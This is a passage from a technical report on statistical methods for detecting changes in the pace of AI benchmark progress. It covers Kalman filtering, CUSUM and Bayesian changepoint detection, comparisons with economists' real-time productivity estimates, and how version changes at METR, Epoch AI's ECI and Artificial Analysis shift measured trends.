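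Holt's exponential smoothing is closer to the Kalman filter. It keeps a level and a slope, forecasts the next score, and corrects both by fixed fractions of the forecast error. OTexts' *8.5 Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* writes it as a state-space model, and the Python library statsmodels can run it through a Kalman filter. When scores arrive at regular intervals with constant noise, the Kalman gains settle at fixed values, so the two methods agree in the long run if the analyst sets Holt's fractions to match. But AI releases come at irregular intervals, and the noise in their scores varies. In its usual form, Holt's method would react the same way to a one-point error after 28 days as after 56, and to a precise score as to a noisy one. It also doesn't produce a margin of error for the slope unless the analyst uses the state-space version.

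Economists often use the Hodrick-Prescott filter to separate a trend x from evenly spaced data y. It chooses the trend that minimises

Σ(yₜ − xₜ)² + λΣ(xₜ₊₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₋₁)²

The first sum penalises distance from the data, and the second penalises changes of slope. As Buncic notes, this corresponds to the local linear trend model without separate steps in the level, where λ is the noise variance divided by the variance of the slope's step. Setting the smoothing parameter λ is therefore another way to choose the drift variance. The customary value for quarterly data is 1,600. In a quarterly ECI series with a noise standard deviation of 1.8, that would mean a drift variance of 0.13, so over a year the slope would typically change by less than 0.4 points per year. The estimated trend would be close to a straight line, and a real change of pace would show up very slowly.

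Hamilton (2016), in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, objects that statistical estimates of λ are usually far below 1,600. He also criticises the filter for producing patterns that have no basis in the data and for giving values at the end of a series that differ greatly from those in the middle. The filter uses data from both sides in the middle of a series but only past data at the end, so its latest trend value is in effect a filtered estimate, which will change as later data arrive. A chart of the full trend hides this because the line looks equally certain throughout. In an earlier draft, Hamilton found that using only past data at every date reduces the spurious patterns but doesn't remove them.

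Hamilton recommends using regression to predict each value from four consecutive earlier ones. Moura (2022), in *Why you should never use the Hodrick-Prescott filter: comment*, replies that this method has the same main drawbacks as the Hodrick-Prescott filter and that its trend lags behind the data by construction. That lag would be a serious flaw for anyone trying to spot a change of pace early. The state-space version has an advantage because it gives the uncertainty of the latest slope.

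### When the basic model is too simple

The basic filter adjusts its slope estimate in proportion to the forecast error, however large the error is. An outlier five standard deviations from the forecast moves the estimate five times as much as a miss of one standard deviation. According to Buncic, the collapse in output during the 2008 financial crisis pulled one model's filtered estimate of US trend growth too low for many quarters afterward. A METR horizon inflated by a few unusual tasks could similarly push the estimated pace of AI progress too high.

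Heavy-tailed noise limits that damage. If the noise follows a Student t distribution, in which extreme errors are more common than in a normal one, large surprises count for less. The correction is proportional to

v × (ν + 1)/(ν + v²)

where v is the surprise in units of the noise scale and ν sets how heavy the tails are. With ν at 5, a surprise of five units leads to the same correction as a surprise of one. The drawback is that a real leap in capability looks like an outlier at first, so the filter will largely ignore it until later models confirm it.

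Score-driven filters update their estimates in whatever direction makes the latest observation more probable. Donker van Heel, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-based filtering under misspecification*, studied how these filters behave when their assumptions are wrong. The standard version, which calculates the correction at the predicted value, became unstable in seven of nine nonlinear test settings when the true quantity varied strongly, and it sometimes diverged. An implicit version, which calculates the correction at the updated value, remained accurate, so it is the safer choice if an analyst doubts the noise model.

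A separate term for jumps in the level helps when there is a specific reason to expect one, such as a new kind of model. The analyst adds variance to the level on that date, so that a surprising score can raise the level without raising the slope as much. With a drift variance of 4, GPT-5.5 Pro's score moved the slope from 14.0 to 14.8. If the analyst had also allowed a jump with a standard deviation of 3 points on that date, the slope would have risen only to 14.3. The analyst can't tell from one score whether the surprise was a jump or a steeper slope, because the two predict different scores only for later models. If the analyst allows a jump at every release, the slope estimate will respond slowly to any change of pace.

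Switching models suit a series that alternates between a few distinct paces. They run a filter for each pace and shift weight toward the one that forecasts better, with a set probability that the pace switches from one release to the next. Suppose the two candidates are the ECI's paces before and after April 2024, 8.3 and 15.5 points a year, and each has a 50% chance in December 2025. If the level is uncertain by one point, GPT-5.3 Codex's score raises the probability of the slow pace only to 54%. After a sudden break, a switching model can adapt faster than one built for many small changes in pace, if one of its candidates is close to the new pace. It works less well when the pace rises gradually or reaches a value nobody has seen before.

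*Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection* (2026) combines a filter with a neural network trained to detect changes in the system's behavior. The filters it builds on learn from many example series whose true hidden values are known. AI benchmarks provide only a few short series, and nobody knows their true levels or slopes, so an analyst would have to train such a filter on simulated data. Its results would depend on the kinds of change included in the simulation.

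Combining several series is the most promising extension for noisy data, because it adds measurements without waiting for more releases. Each benchmark gets its own level, noise and conversion factor, but all share one slope:

slope of series i = bᵢ × shared slope

With nine releases in a year, the standard error of the slope is about 14% of the usual pace for the ECI and 19% for METR's horizon. If the errors were independent, combining the two series would reduce the standard error to 11%. The real gain is probably smaller because they overlap in models and subject matter.

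The conversion factors bᵢ must also stay constant. At current paces, one doubling of METR's horizon corresponds to about five ECI points. If AI systems improve faster at long programming tasks than at everything else, that ratio changes, and a model with one shared slope will average two different trends. Giving each series its own small drift guards against this but makes the estimates somewhat less precise. A benchmark close to its ceiling needs a curved link between ability and score, like the one in the ECI's formula. Otherwise its flattening scores would lower the shared slope even if AI progress had not slowed.

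## How soon can a change be detected, and how often is the alarm false?

A break test examines a record once, but someone who follows the record as it grows has to decide after every release whether to report a change. As in a search over many break dates, every extra test raises the risk of a false alarm, and the risk keeps rising for as long as the testing goes on. Sequential detection methods, in which the analyst repeats the test as each result arrives, account for this. Analysts judge such a method by its detection delay, which is how long it takes to detect a real change, and by how long it usually runs before a false alarm.

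### Adding up the surprises

The CUSUM rule, short for cumulative sum, dates from 1954, when the statistician E. S. Page proposed it for inspecting factory output. The analyst forecasts each new score from the old trend line, divides the error by the score's standard error σ, and adds the result to a running total:

z = (score − forecast)/σ

S = max(0, previous S + z − k)

The rule raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. It subtracts a small allowance, k, each time so that ordinary noise keeps returning S to zero. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best k is half the shift that the analyst wants to catch. This is because, if the noise is normal and surprises average δ after a change instead of zero, a surprise of z adds δ(z − δ/2) to the log odds of a change. With k at δ/2, S therefore measures the evidence for a change at the past date that best fits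 the data.

Suppose the ECI rises by 14 points a year, eight record-setting models come out each year, and σ is 1.8 points. If the pace doubles, the true level rises another 1.75 points above the old trend line with each release, or about one standard error. In the invented series below, the pace doubles just after the fifth release, and k is 0.5.

| Release | Surprise z | Running total S |
|---|---|---|
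| 1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 4.1 | 7.4 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the rule detects the change at the seventh release, three months after it happened, but gives a false alarm at the third. A threshold of 3 avoids the false alarm and detects the change at the eighth release. A threshold of 5 detects it only at the ninth, six months after the change.

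Engineers describe this trade-off by the average run length, which the software company SAS defines as the expected number of samples before a signal. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. For k = 0.5 and h = 5, SigmaXL, another software company, gives an average of 465 observations before a false alarm. That figure is for a chart that detects both rises and falls, and it roughly doubles for a chart that detects only rises. The false alarm figures for the lower thresholds come from a standard approximation. The delays are rough averages for a doubling of the ECI's pace.

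| Threshold h | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay after a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 21 releases, or 2.6 years | 3 months |
| 3 | 118 releases, or 15 years | 4 months |
| 5 | 930 releases, or 116 years | 5 to 6 months |

If the analyst knows the old line exactly, as these figures assume, a threshold of 3 looks worthwhile, since it adds about a month of delay and makes false alarms almost six times rarer. But a slope estimated from nine releases in a year has a standard error of 1.9 points a year. If the estimate is too low by that much, later scores will tend to land further and further above the line, and the total will pass 3 within about 15 months even though the pace never changed.

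The analyst can allow for this by using the surprises from a Kalman filter, because their expected size includes the uncertainty of the slope. But the filter adjusts its slope after each surprise, so the surprises shrink as it adapts to the new pace. If the running total hasn't crossed the threshold by the time the filter has adapted, the total may never cross it.

An analyst also can't tell from an alarm what kind of change took place. A one-time jump of one standard error leaves every later score above the old line, so it too can set off an alarm. With a threshold of 5, this takes 10.4 observations on average, according to SigmaXL's figures. Starting the total at half the threshold cuts the delay to 6.4 observations, but it also shortens the average run before a false alarm from 465 observations to 430. The head start helps only if the change has already happened when monitoring begins,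 so it suits an analyst who starts watching because of a particular event, such as the release of a new kind of model.

### A probability for each possible date

CUSUM gives a yes or no. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, describe a method that gives probabilities instead. It tracks the run length, which is the time since the last change, and assigns a probability to every possible value. When a new observation arrives, the method

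1. predicts it separately for each possible run length, using only the data since that supposed change
2. multiplies the probability of each run length by how well it predicted the observation
3. moves a fraction H of each probability to a run length of zero, for the possibility that a change has just happened, and lengthens the run by one for the rest
4. rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

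The hazard rate H is the chance of a change at each step. If changes come once every 32 releases on average, H is 1/32. The analyst has to choose H, and the choice matters a great deal in a short series. The next table applies a simplified version of the method to the nine-release example. This version allows at most one change and assumes that a change would double the pace.

| Assumed average time between changes | Probability of a change after release 3 | After release 7 | After release 8 |
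|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 52% | 78% | 98% |
| 4 years | 19% | 44% | 92% |
| 16 years | 6% | 16% | 73% |

An analyst who expects a change every year would think at the third release that the pace had probably changed, which is the same false alarm that the low CUSUM threshold gave. One who expects a change every 16 years would still doubt it at the seventh release, two releases after the pace doubled. By the eighth, all three analysts would believe the pace had changed, and the most probable date is the correct one. The hazard rate therefore has much the same effect as a CUSUM threshold, but the analyst can justify it with an argument about how often the pace changes. The ECI's record provides little evidence for such an argument, because it contains one apparent break in about four years.

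The full method estimates the new pace from the data since the supposed change instead of requiring it in advance, which takes longer. In Adams and MacKay's demonstration on measurements from the drilling of a well, the predictions became more uncertain right after each change, because the method had discarded the older data. This is sensible, but it leaves the analyst knowing least about the pace just when people most want to know it. The well provided 4,050 measurements, with an expected gap of 250 measurements between changes, while the ECI's frontier series has around two dozen models in total.

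The basic version also assumes that the data within a run come from a fixed distribution, and that the parameters after a change are unrelated to those before it. Benchmark scores follow a trend, and when the trend changes, the new line starts where the old one ended. An analyst would therefore have to fit a line to each run and carry the level over from one run to the next.

### How quickly did simulated accelerations show up?

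The most direct evidence about AI series comes from simulations by Ho and colleagues, which tested how soon the method behind the ECI would detect a sudden acceleration, such as one caused by AI systems automating AI research. The capability of the simulated models rose at a constant rate until a date such as the start of 2027, then rose faster, while benchmarks kept getting harder at the old pace. In the example settings, 600 models came out over ten years, each model took a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, and only scores between 5% and 95% counted.

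Ho and colleagues then estimated capabilities from these scores alone and fitted two joined lines, mainly to the frontier models, estimating the break date as part of the fit. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the two slopes exceeded a threshold. They varied the size of the acceleration (2, 4 or 8 times), the noise (from half to four times a baseline) and the share of models that accelerated (25% or all).

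At baseline noise, a doubling in the pace of progress was detected within two to three months if all models accelerated. Noise had by far the largest effect on the delay. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

Noise delays detection by about as much as theory predicts. When releases arrive at a steady rate, the standard error of a slope is proportional to σ/T^1.5, where σ is the noise level and T is the length of the period. If the noise is eight times as large, averaging it out takes four times as long (8^(2/3) = 4). By the same rule, a delay of two to three months at baseline noise would become five to eight months at four times that level.

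The size of the acceleration affected the detection delay much less than this formula implies. A fourfold acceleration adds three times as much slope as a doubling, so the delay should roughly halve. In the simulations, the delay was only slightly shorter, and an eightfold acceleration was detected no sooner than a fourfold one. Ho and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it.

Their method also raised many false alarms. When they simulated data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Their paper refers readers to an appendix for details, but the appendix describes only how the simulated data were made, not which conditions gave 14% and which gave 54%, so an analyst can't tell which figure applies to the real ECI. Some of the appendix's settings also differ from those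 in the main text, such as accelerations of 2.5 and 5 times and a narrow scenario in which 10% of models accelerate.

Detecting a real change in pace would probably take longer than two to three months at the same false alarm rate. In the appendix's example, the noise is 0.05 capability units, about one month of progress at the paper's measured pace of 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI's intervals for the leading models of 2026 imply errors of nearly seven weeks of progress. The simulation also assumes that models' errors are independent and that the pace of progress changes all at once. In a summary for Epoch AI, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that real accelerations may be more gradual and need other methods. They also write there that the method reliably detects a doubling within two to three months, but they don't mention false alarms, so people who read only the summary would have far too much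 confidence in an alarm.

The paper calls the detection method "ad hoc" and suggests using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. It says an alarm should not count as definitive without other evidence, and recommends better methods from the sequential testing literature, which would include CUSUM.

Ho and colleagues also ran the method on real scores. It estimated a break in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. The ratio was 1.95, just short of their threshold of 2, so there was no alarm. Adding the sparser data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7. But models released later have stayed close to the faster pace, so the method missed a change that was probably real. The threshold is strict, since even if the pace had exactly doubled, the estimated ratio would fall below 2 about half the time. The run also doesn't show how quickly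 the method can detect a change in real data, because it used scores up to late 2025, a year and a half after the break.

### What is an alarm worth?

A 38% false alarm rate doesn't mean that an alarm is right 62% of the time. That depends on how likely a change was beforehand, and on how often the method detects real ones. Bayes' rule combines the three:

probability that an alarm is right = pd/(pd + (1 − p)f)

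Here p is the prior probability of a change, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. Ho and colleagues don't state a detection rate, so the table uses an assumed rate of 90%. A prior of 10% would suit a routine check, since that is roughly the chance of a break in any given half-year if breaks come every four or five years. A prior of 50% would need strong outside evidence, such as evidence that developers had automated much of their research.

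| False alarm rate | Alarm is right, prior of 10% | Alarm is right, prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (lowest in the simulations) | 42% | 87% |
| 38% (average) | 21% | 70% |
| 54% (highest) | 16% | 63% |

An alarm multiplies the odds of a real change by only 2.4 (0.9/0.38), so about four out of five alarms in a routine check would be false at the average rate. Even a method that caught every real change would do little better, because it would raise just as many false alarms.

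The absence of an alarm is stronger evidence against a doubling in pace than an alarm is for one. It divides the odds of a doubling by about six, which lowers a prior of 10% to 2% and a prior of 50% to 14%. But the method can miss smaller changes, as it missed the one in 2024.

A second alarm from an independent series would help considerably. If each alarm multiplied the odds of a real change by 2.4, two would raise a prior of 10% to 38%. Alarms on both the ECI and METR's time horizon would raise it less, because the two series overlap too much to be independent. Rerunning the same method on the same index a month later adds even less.

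### How economists did with the same problem

Economists have tried for decades to detect changes in growth rates using noisy data that are later revised, and they have checked how accurate their estimates were. Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, studied the output gap, the percentage by which an economy's output is above or below its trend. Central banks use it when deciding whether to raise interest rates. The study estimated the gap with eight methods, using the US data available in each quarter from 1966 to 1997, and compared the results with estimates from the data available in early 2000.

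Later revisions to the estimated gap were about as large as the gap. With the Hodrick-Prescott filter, the final estimates of the gap had a standard deviation of 1.7% of output, and the typical revision was 1.8%. For five of the eight methods, the real-time estimate had the wrong sign more than 40% of the time, so an economy that seemed to be below its trend was often above it.

The estimates changed mainly because later quarters arrived, and less because statistical agencies revised their output figures. To separate the two effects, Orphanides and van Norden repeated the real-time exercise with the final figures, still using only the quarters up to each date. For the Hodrick-Prescott filter, the later quarters typically changed the estimate by 1.6% of output, and the revised figures by 0.7%. Most of the problem would therefore have remained even with perfect data, because the trend at the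 end of a series is so hard to estimate.

The worst errors came from methods that assumed a constant growth rate. US growth slowed after 1973, so a single straight line fitted to the whole record became too steep. Real-time estimates from this line put output 3.5% below trend on average, whereas in hindsight output was 1.3% above. A line with a break in 1973 did much better, but economists could not have used it immediately. Based on the debate at the time, Orphanides and van Norden included the break only in estimates from 1977 onward, more than three years after it happened. Formal break tests gave a similar date.

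Two of the methods added a second series, inflation, which tends to rise when output is above trend. Both had larger revisions than the simpler versions without it, and the extra parameters were hard to estimate. Combining the ECI with other benchmarks may likewise fail to estimate the ECI's slope more precisely.

The stated margins of error were more reliable for some methods than for others. A model with a constant trend growth rate implied revisions of about 1.9% of output, but the actual revisions were 2.8%. Implied and actual revisions almost matched for a model that let the growth rate drift, as the local linear trend model does. *Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* argues that a poor point estimate can still be useful if its margin of error is accurate.

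Productivity growth (growth in output per hour of work) is an even closer parallel, because the growth rate itself is the quantity of interest. US productivity grew by about 3% a year until the mid-1960s and by 1.5% a year in the 1970s. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the forecasts that US economists published at the time. The president's Council of Economic Advisers put the long-run rate at 2.8% in 1970, 2.4% in 1974 and 2.1% in 1977, and did not lower it to 1.5% until 1979. Economists took about five years to recognize the full size of the slowdown.

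Growth returned to nearly 3% in the late 1990s. Most economists now date that acceleration to the middle of the decade, but the forecasts hardly changed until 1999.

| Long-run growth forecast, % a year | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
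| Kalman filter on the data of each year | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

The last row comes from a simple filter that Edge and colleagues ran on each year's vintage of the data. Each year, the filter adjusted its estimate of long-run growth by 11.5% of the latest surprise. At that rate, the estimate takes between five and six years to move halfway to a new growth rate. The forecasters revised their estimates at about the same speed, even though they had other information to draw on.

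Part of the delay came from the data. In January 1997 the official figures put productivity growth for 1996 at 0.7%, and two years later they put it at 2.5%. The published data showed no acceleration until 1998. A faster filter would have reacted sooner but less steadily. One that moved its estimate by 22% of each surprise cut it from 2.8% in 1974 to 1.3% in 1975, well before the Council did, but had raised it back to 1.9% by 1977. An observer who followed it would have announced the slowdown early and then partly retracted the claim.

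A new rate may not last even after everyone has recognised it. Some economists thought the US productivity gains of the 1990s marked the start of permanently faster growth. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a discussion paper from Australia's central bank, infers from how quickly such views changed that long-run growth changes often, is hard to identify in real time, or both.

### Does the economists' experience carry over to AI?

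Changes in US productivity growth and in the pace of AI benchmark progress are hard to detect for the same basic reasons. The latest estimates are the least certain, later data change them, and revisions to old figures can hide a change or make one appear where there was none. The shifts are also of similar relative size. US productivity growth halved and then doubled, and the ECI's pace rose by 85%.

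But AI's trend should be easier to follow, because the noise is smaller relative to the changes. Annual productivity growth varies by about as much as the shifts economists were trying to detect. On the ECI, the change in 2024 was about 3.7 times the standard error of a slope estimated from nine releases in a year. Economists would need to average about 14 years of productivity growth to reach that ratio.

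A longer record reduces the error in the estimated slope much faster for AI benchmarks than for productivity, because an error in one benchmark score has no effect on the true level of the next model. Edge and colleagues model a surprise in productivity as a permanent change in its level, so the next year starts from there. Benchmarks lose some of this advantage if AI progress comes partly in lasting jumps, which behave like the surprises in productivity.

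Economists were better off in another respect, because they had about 25 years of fast growth before the slowdown began and so knew the old rate well. The ECI has far too little data from before April 2024 to estimate its earlier rate of growth that well.

Detecting a change late also matters more in AI than in economics. The US economy in 1977 was still much like that of 1973, but at 14 points a year, the ECI frontier would rise by 42 points in three years, more than the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.

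## What happens to the trend when a benchmark or index changes version?

Testers revise AI benchmark series, as statistical agencies revise productivity figures, and a new version can change the trend even when the AI models stay the same. METR listed Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon as 289 minutes in December 2025, 320 minutes in January 2026 after changing its tasks, and 293 minutes in March after a correction.

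### Four kinds of change

| Change | Effect on the level | Effect on the slope | Old models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | Shifts it | Changes it if the new tasks spread strong and weak models further apart or closer together | Stay on the old version unless someone reruns the models |
| Corrected tasks | Shifts it | Usually changes it, because an error rarely costs all models the same | Need a rerun, or a rescoring of saved answers |
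| New estimation method | May shift it | Changes it if the method affects strong and weak models differently | Can all change at once, because the raw results are the same |
| Re-estimation with new data | Small shifts | Small changes | Can change at every update |

An analyst can measure the effect by comparing models that have scores on both versions:

new score = a + b × old score

The constant a moves the whole trend up or down, and b multiplies its slope. If every model has a score on the new version, the ratio of the slopes before and after a trend break stays the same, because b multiplies both. If old models keep their old scores, the series jumps at the changeover and then continues at b times its former slope. A break test could detect a break there even if the pace of progress hasn't changed.

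Correcting a benchmark's tasks can easily change the slope of its trend. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath and issued a corrected set. If a tenth of a test's answer key is wrong, so that correct solutions count as failures, a model able to solve 20% of the problems scores 18%, and one able to solve 90% scores 81%. Correcting the key raises the weak model's score by 2 percentage points and the strong one's by 9. On a test as steep as ARC-AGI, those gains equal 0.6 and 3.6 points on the ECI's scale, so the correction makes progress look faster. Closing a loophole that lets models pass without solving the problem has the opposite effect if strong models exploit it more often.

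### METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It removed 15, revised 53 and added 73, so only 102 of the 228 tasks carried over unchanged. The new suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. This narrowed the intervals for the strongest models. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times. But METR has human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relies on estimates for the others.

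The new suite lowered the horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones. The original GPT-4 fell by 35% and GPT-4 Turbo by 57%, while o3 rose by 29%, GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. METR's announcement lists old and new horizons for seven models. A line through these seven pairs, measured in doublings, has a slope b of 1.26, so one doubling on the old tasks corresponds to about 1.26 doublings on the new ones. The two versions give the same horizon at roughly one hour.

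The doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which METR describes as 20% more rapid progress. The doubling time is about 20% shorter, but the slope is 26% steeper, in line with the b of 1.26. Among the record-setting models in METR's list, almost three-quarters of the steepening comes from the lower horizons of the two GPT-4 models from 2023, so progress looks faster mainly because the starting point is lower.

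The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days. But METR kept the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of rerunning them on the new tasks, so this trend combines two scales. The pace since 2023 was 1.19 times the pace since 2019 on the old tasks, and it is 1.50 times on the combined series. Some of that apparent acceleration could come from combining the scales, and nobody knows how the three early models would have done on the new tasks.

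The speed-up during 2024 is less sensitive to the version. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days on the old version to 89 on the new one, but on both versions the pace since 2024 was about 1.5 times the pace since 2023. Both trend lines in each comparison use the same version of the tasks, so the stretching largely cancels out.

METR notes that the new estimate of the doubling time since 2023 falls within the old estimate's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. However, that interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share many tasks, so a difference of this size is more surprising than the interval suggests. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

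METR also changed its harness, the software and settings it uses to run the models. To isolate the effect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both harnesses. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old harness, and o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes with the old harness to 78 with the new one. On the new tasks, the three models tested had nearly the same horizons with either harness. METR concludes that the harness explains only a small part of the overall change.

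The tasks changed again in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results. The update includes more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker at judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America. The same model could therefore have a shorter horizon on the new tasks.

### A correction that lowered the slope

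In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it calculated horizons. When fitting each model's success curve, it had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. The strongest models succeed on most of the suite, so their curves fall to 50% near or beyond the length of its longest tasks. Flattening those curves moved the 50% point to longer tasks, which made the horizons too long. For weak models, the penalty tended to make horizons too short.

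Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. A 20% reduction is a loss of 0.32 doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, the horizon grew by about 8.1 doublings between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If the reduction grew steadily from zero to 20% over that period, the horizon would have grown by about 7.8 doublings instead, which would lower the slope by 4% and raise the doubling time to 136 days.

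The same correction matters more over a short period. If it cut the newest model's estimate by 20% and left a year-old model's unchanged, growth over that year would fall from 2.8 doublings to 2.5, and the doubling time would rise from 131 days to 148. This is close to the largest effect the correction could have had, because it probably lowered the estimates for most year-old models too.

### Scores that change when new data arrive

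Each new result can change the ECI's estimate of a benchmark's difficulty, which can change the scores of the models tested on that benchmark. Only the two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, keep fixed scores. If new data widened the estimated gap between them by 5%, each point would represent more progress and every slope would fall by about 5%, but the ratios between slopes would stay the same.

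Two editions of the index published by Epoch AI, one with models up to December 2025 and another with data from 1 September 2026, show the size of these revisions.

| Model | Earlier edition | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.8 | 126.2 |
| o1 | 142.3 | 142.7 |
| o3-pro | 148.8 | 147.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 |

Most of the changes are well within the published intervals, but they can still affect the trend. GPT-5.2 was two points below Gemini 3 Pro in the earlier edition and is now slightly above it. Eight reasoning models, from o1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro, set records in both editions. A line fitted to their scores rises by 13.5 points a year in the earlier edition and 12.6 in the later one, a difference of about half the slope's standard error.

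A corrected release date can matter as much as a corrected score. The earlier edition dates Gemini 1.5 Pro to 24 May 2024 and gives it 132.3 points, which made it one of the 17 record-setters in Epoch AI's break test. The September edition lists a May version with 127.2 points and a 24 September version with 132.7 points, which came out after o1-mini had already scored higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet becomes a record-setter in June, replacing the May version of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

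Repeating the break test with this one change moves the best break date from 8 April 2024 to mid-May. The slope ratio rises from 1.85 to about 2.0, and the evidence for a break becomes slightly stronger. So the wrong date did not create the break, but details like this affect the month in which the test places it.

### An index that keeps replacing its tests

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of AI models, publishes an index that averages results from several benchmarks. Unlike the ECI's formula, a plain average doesn't adjust for difficulty, so replacing an easy benchmark with a hard one lowers the scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the index and 53 on version 4.3. Claude Opus 5 had led version 4.1.1 with 63. A chart that joined Claude Opus 5's 63 to GPT-6 Astra's 53 would show a ten-point drop, eight points of which would come from the version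 change.

Artificial Analysis changed its index in several ways within a few months. Version 4.1.1 replaced the AI models that grade some of the answers, which raised scores slightly. Version 4.3 added a newer edition of Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer terminal, and the company also replaced a banking test with a test of automated office tasks. Half of the weight in version 5.0.1 goes to new tests or new selections of questions, based on a comparison of version 4.3's weights with those in the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

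In version 5.0.1, one component of the index, AA-Briefcase, changed only in its estimation method. AA-Briefcase rates models on long office projects, partly by comparing their work in pairs, and produces an Elo rating like those in chess. The new method changed the ratings but mostly kept the ranking. Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating when it adds the model to the index, so later comparisons don't change old scores, but any error in the original rating also stays.

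The blogger datamager tried to recover a continuous trend from these versions. The method estimates the difficulty of each new benchmark from models that already have a score, then uses that difficulty to score newer models. The highest score on the index fell from 69 in August 2025, when GPT-5 led, to 61 nearly a year later, after GPT-5.6 came out. On datamager's linked scale, GPT-5 has 1,571 points and GPT-5.6 Sol has 1,900.

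Adding benchmarks left the old scores in this series unchanged, but only because the method holds them fixed. A better test was to measure old models again using only the new benchmarks. Their scores stayed within 1% of their original values, or up to 19 points for a model at 1,900. That equals about two to three weeks of progress at datamager's estimated rates.

### Three ways to join two versions

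The most direct fix is to rerun the old models on the new version. This requires no assumption about how the versions relate, but developers withdraw old models, and some no longer work with current testing software. METR could re-estimate only 14 of its 33 models, partly for these reasons. It had run the original GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks with its old testing software just before those models became unavailable.

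The second repair is to link the versions through models tested on both. Statisticians use a similar method, called chain-linking, when they replace the basket of goods in a price index. They price both baskets for the same month and adjust the new series to meet the old one. In the invented example below, a new model comes out every three months.

| Model | Old version | New version | Difference |
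|---|---|---|---|
| A | 149.0 | 140.0 | 9.0 |
| B | 152.5 | 145.5 | 7.0 |
| C | 156.0 | 148.0 | 8.0 |
| D | not tested | 151.5 | – |

The average difference is 8 points, so D would score 159.5 on the old version. That is 3.5 points above C, a pace of 14 points a year. If the analyst had linked the versions through A alone, D would score 160.5 and the pace since C would seem to be 18 points a year. Linking through B alone would give a score of 158.5 and a pace of 10 points a year.

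Averaging three models reduces this error but doesn't remove it. If each score has a standard error of 1.8 points and the errors are independent, each difference has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the average of three differences has a standard error of 1.5. The link error shifts every later score by the same amount, so it creates a false change in slope. The next table shows how a link that is 1.5 points too high affects a line fitted to the latest nine scores, spread over a year.

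| Scores since the changeover | Error in the slope, points a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 0 |

The estimated current pace is furthest off about half a year after the changeover and is right again once all nine scores come from the new version. Releases before then don't average the error out because they all share it. In a line fitted to five years of releases at the same rate, a link error four releases from the end would add only about 0.15 points a year to the slope. A recent version change is a serious problem for someone watching for a new trend, but it hardly affects the long-run slope.

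Frequent version changes make this worse because each link adds its own error. After three links of this quality, the newest scores have a combined error of about 2.6 points relative to the oldest.

Shared models that are close in ability also can't show whether the new version stretches the scale. In the example, the estimate of b would have a standard error of about 0.5, which is too large to distinguish a version that leaves the measured pace unchanged from one that raises it by half. If the three models were spread evenly over 30 points instead of 7, the standard error would be about 0.12. An analyst should rerun some much weaker models as well as the latest ones.

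The third repair is to estimate the offset within the trend model. In a state-space model, the equation for each score becomes

score = level + version offset + noise

The old version's offset is set to zero, and the statistical model estimates the new version's offset along with the level and slope. If the new version also stretches the scale, the level needs a multiplier too. Estimating the offset this way, rather than linking the versions in a separate step, includes its uncertainty in the slope's margin of error. With nine releases in a year and a version change after the fifth, the standard error of a constant slope is 1.9 points a year if the offset is known exactly, about 2.5 if three models are scored on both versions, and 3.7 if none are.

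The ECI's formula can account for a version change in a single benchmark if Epoch AI enters the corrected version as a separate benchmark. The fit then gives that version its own difficulty and steepness. This still requires enough models with scores on both the corrected version and other benchmarks.
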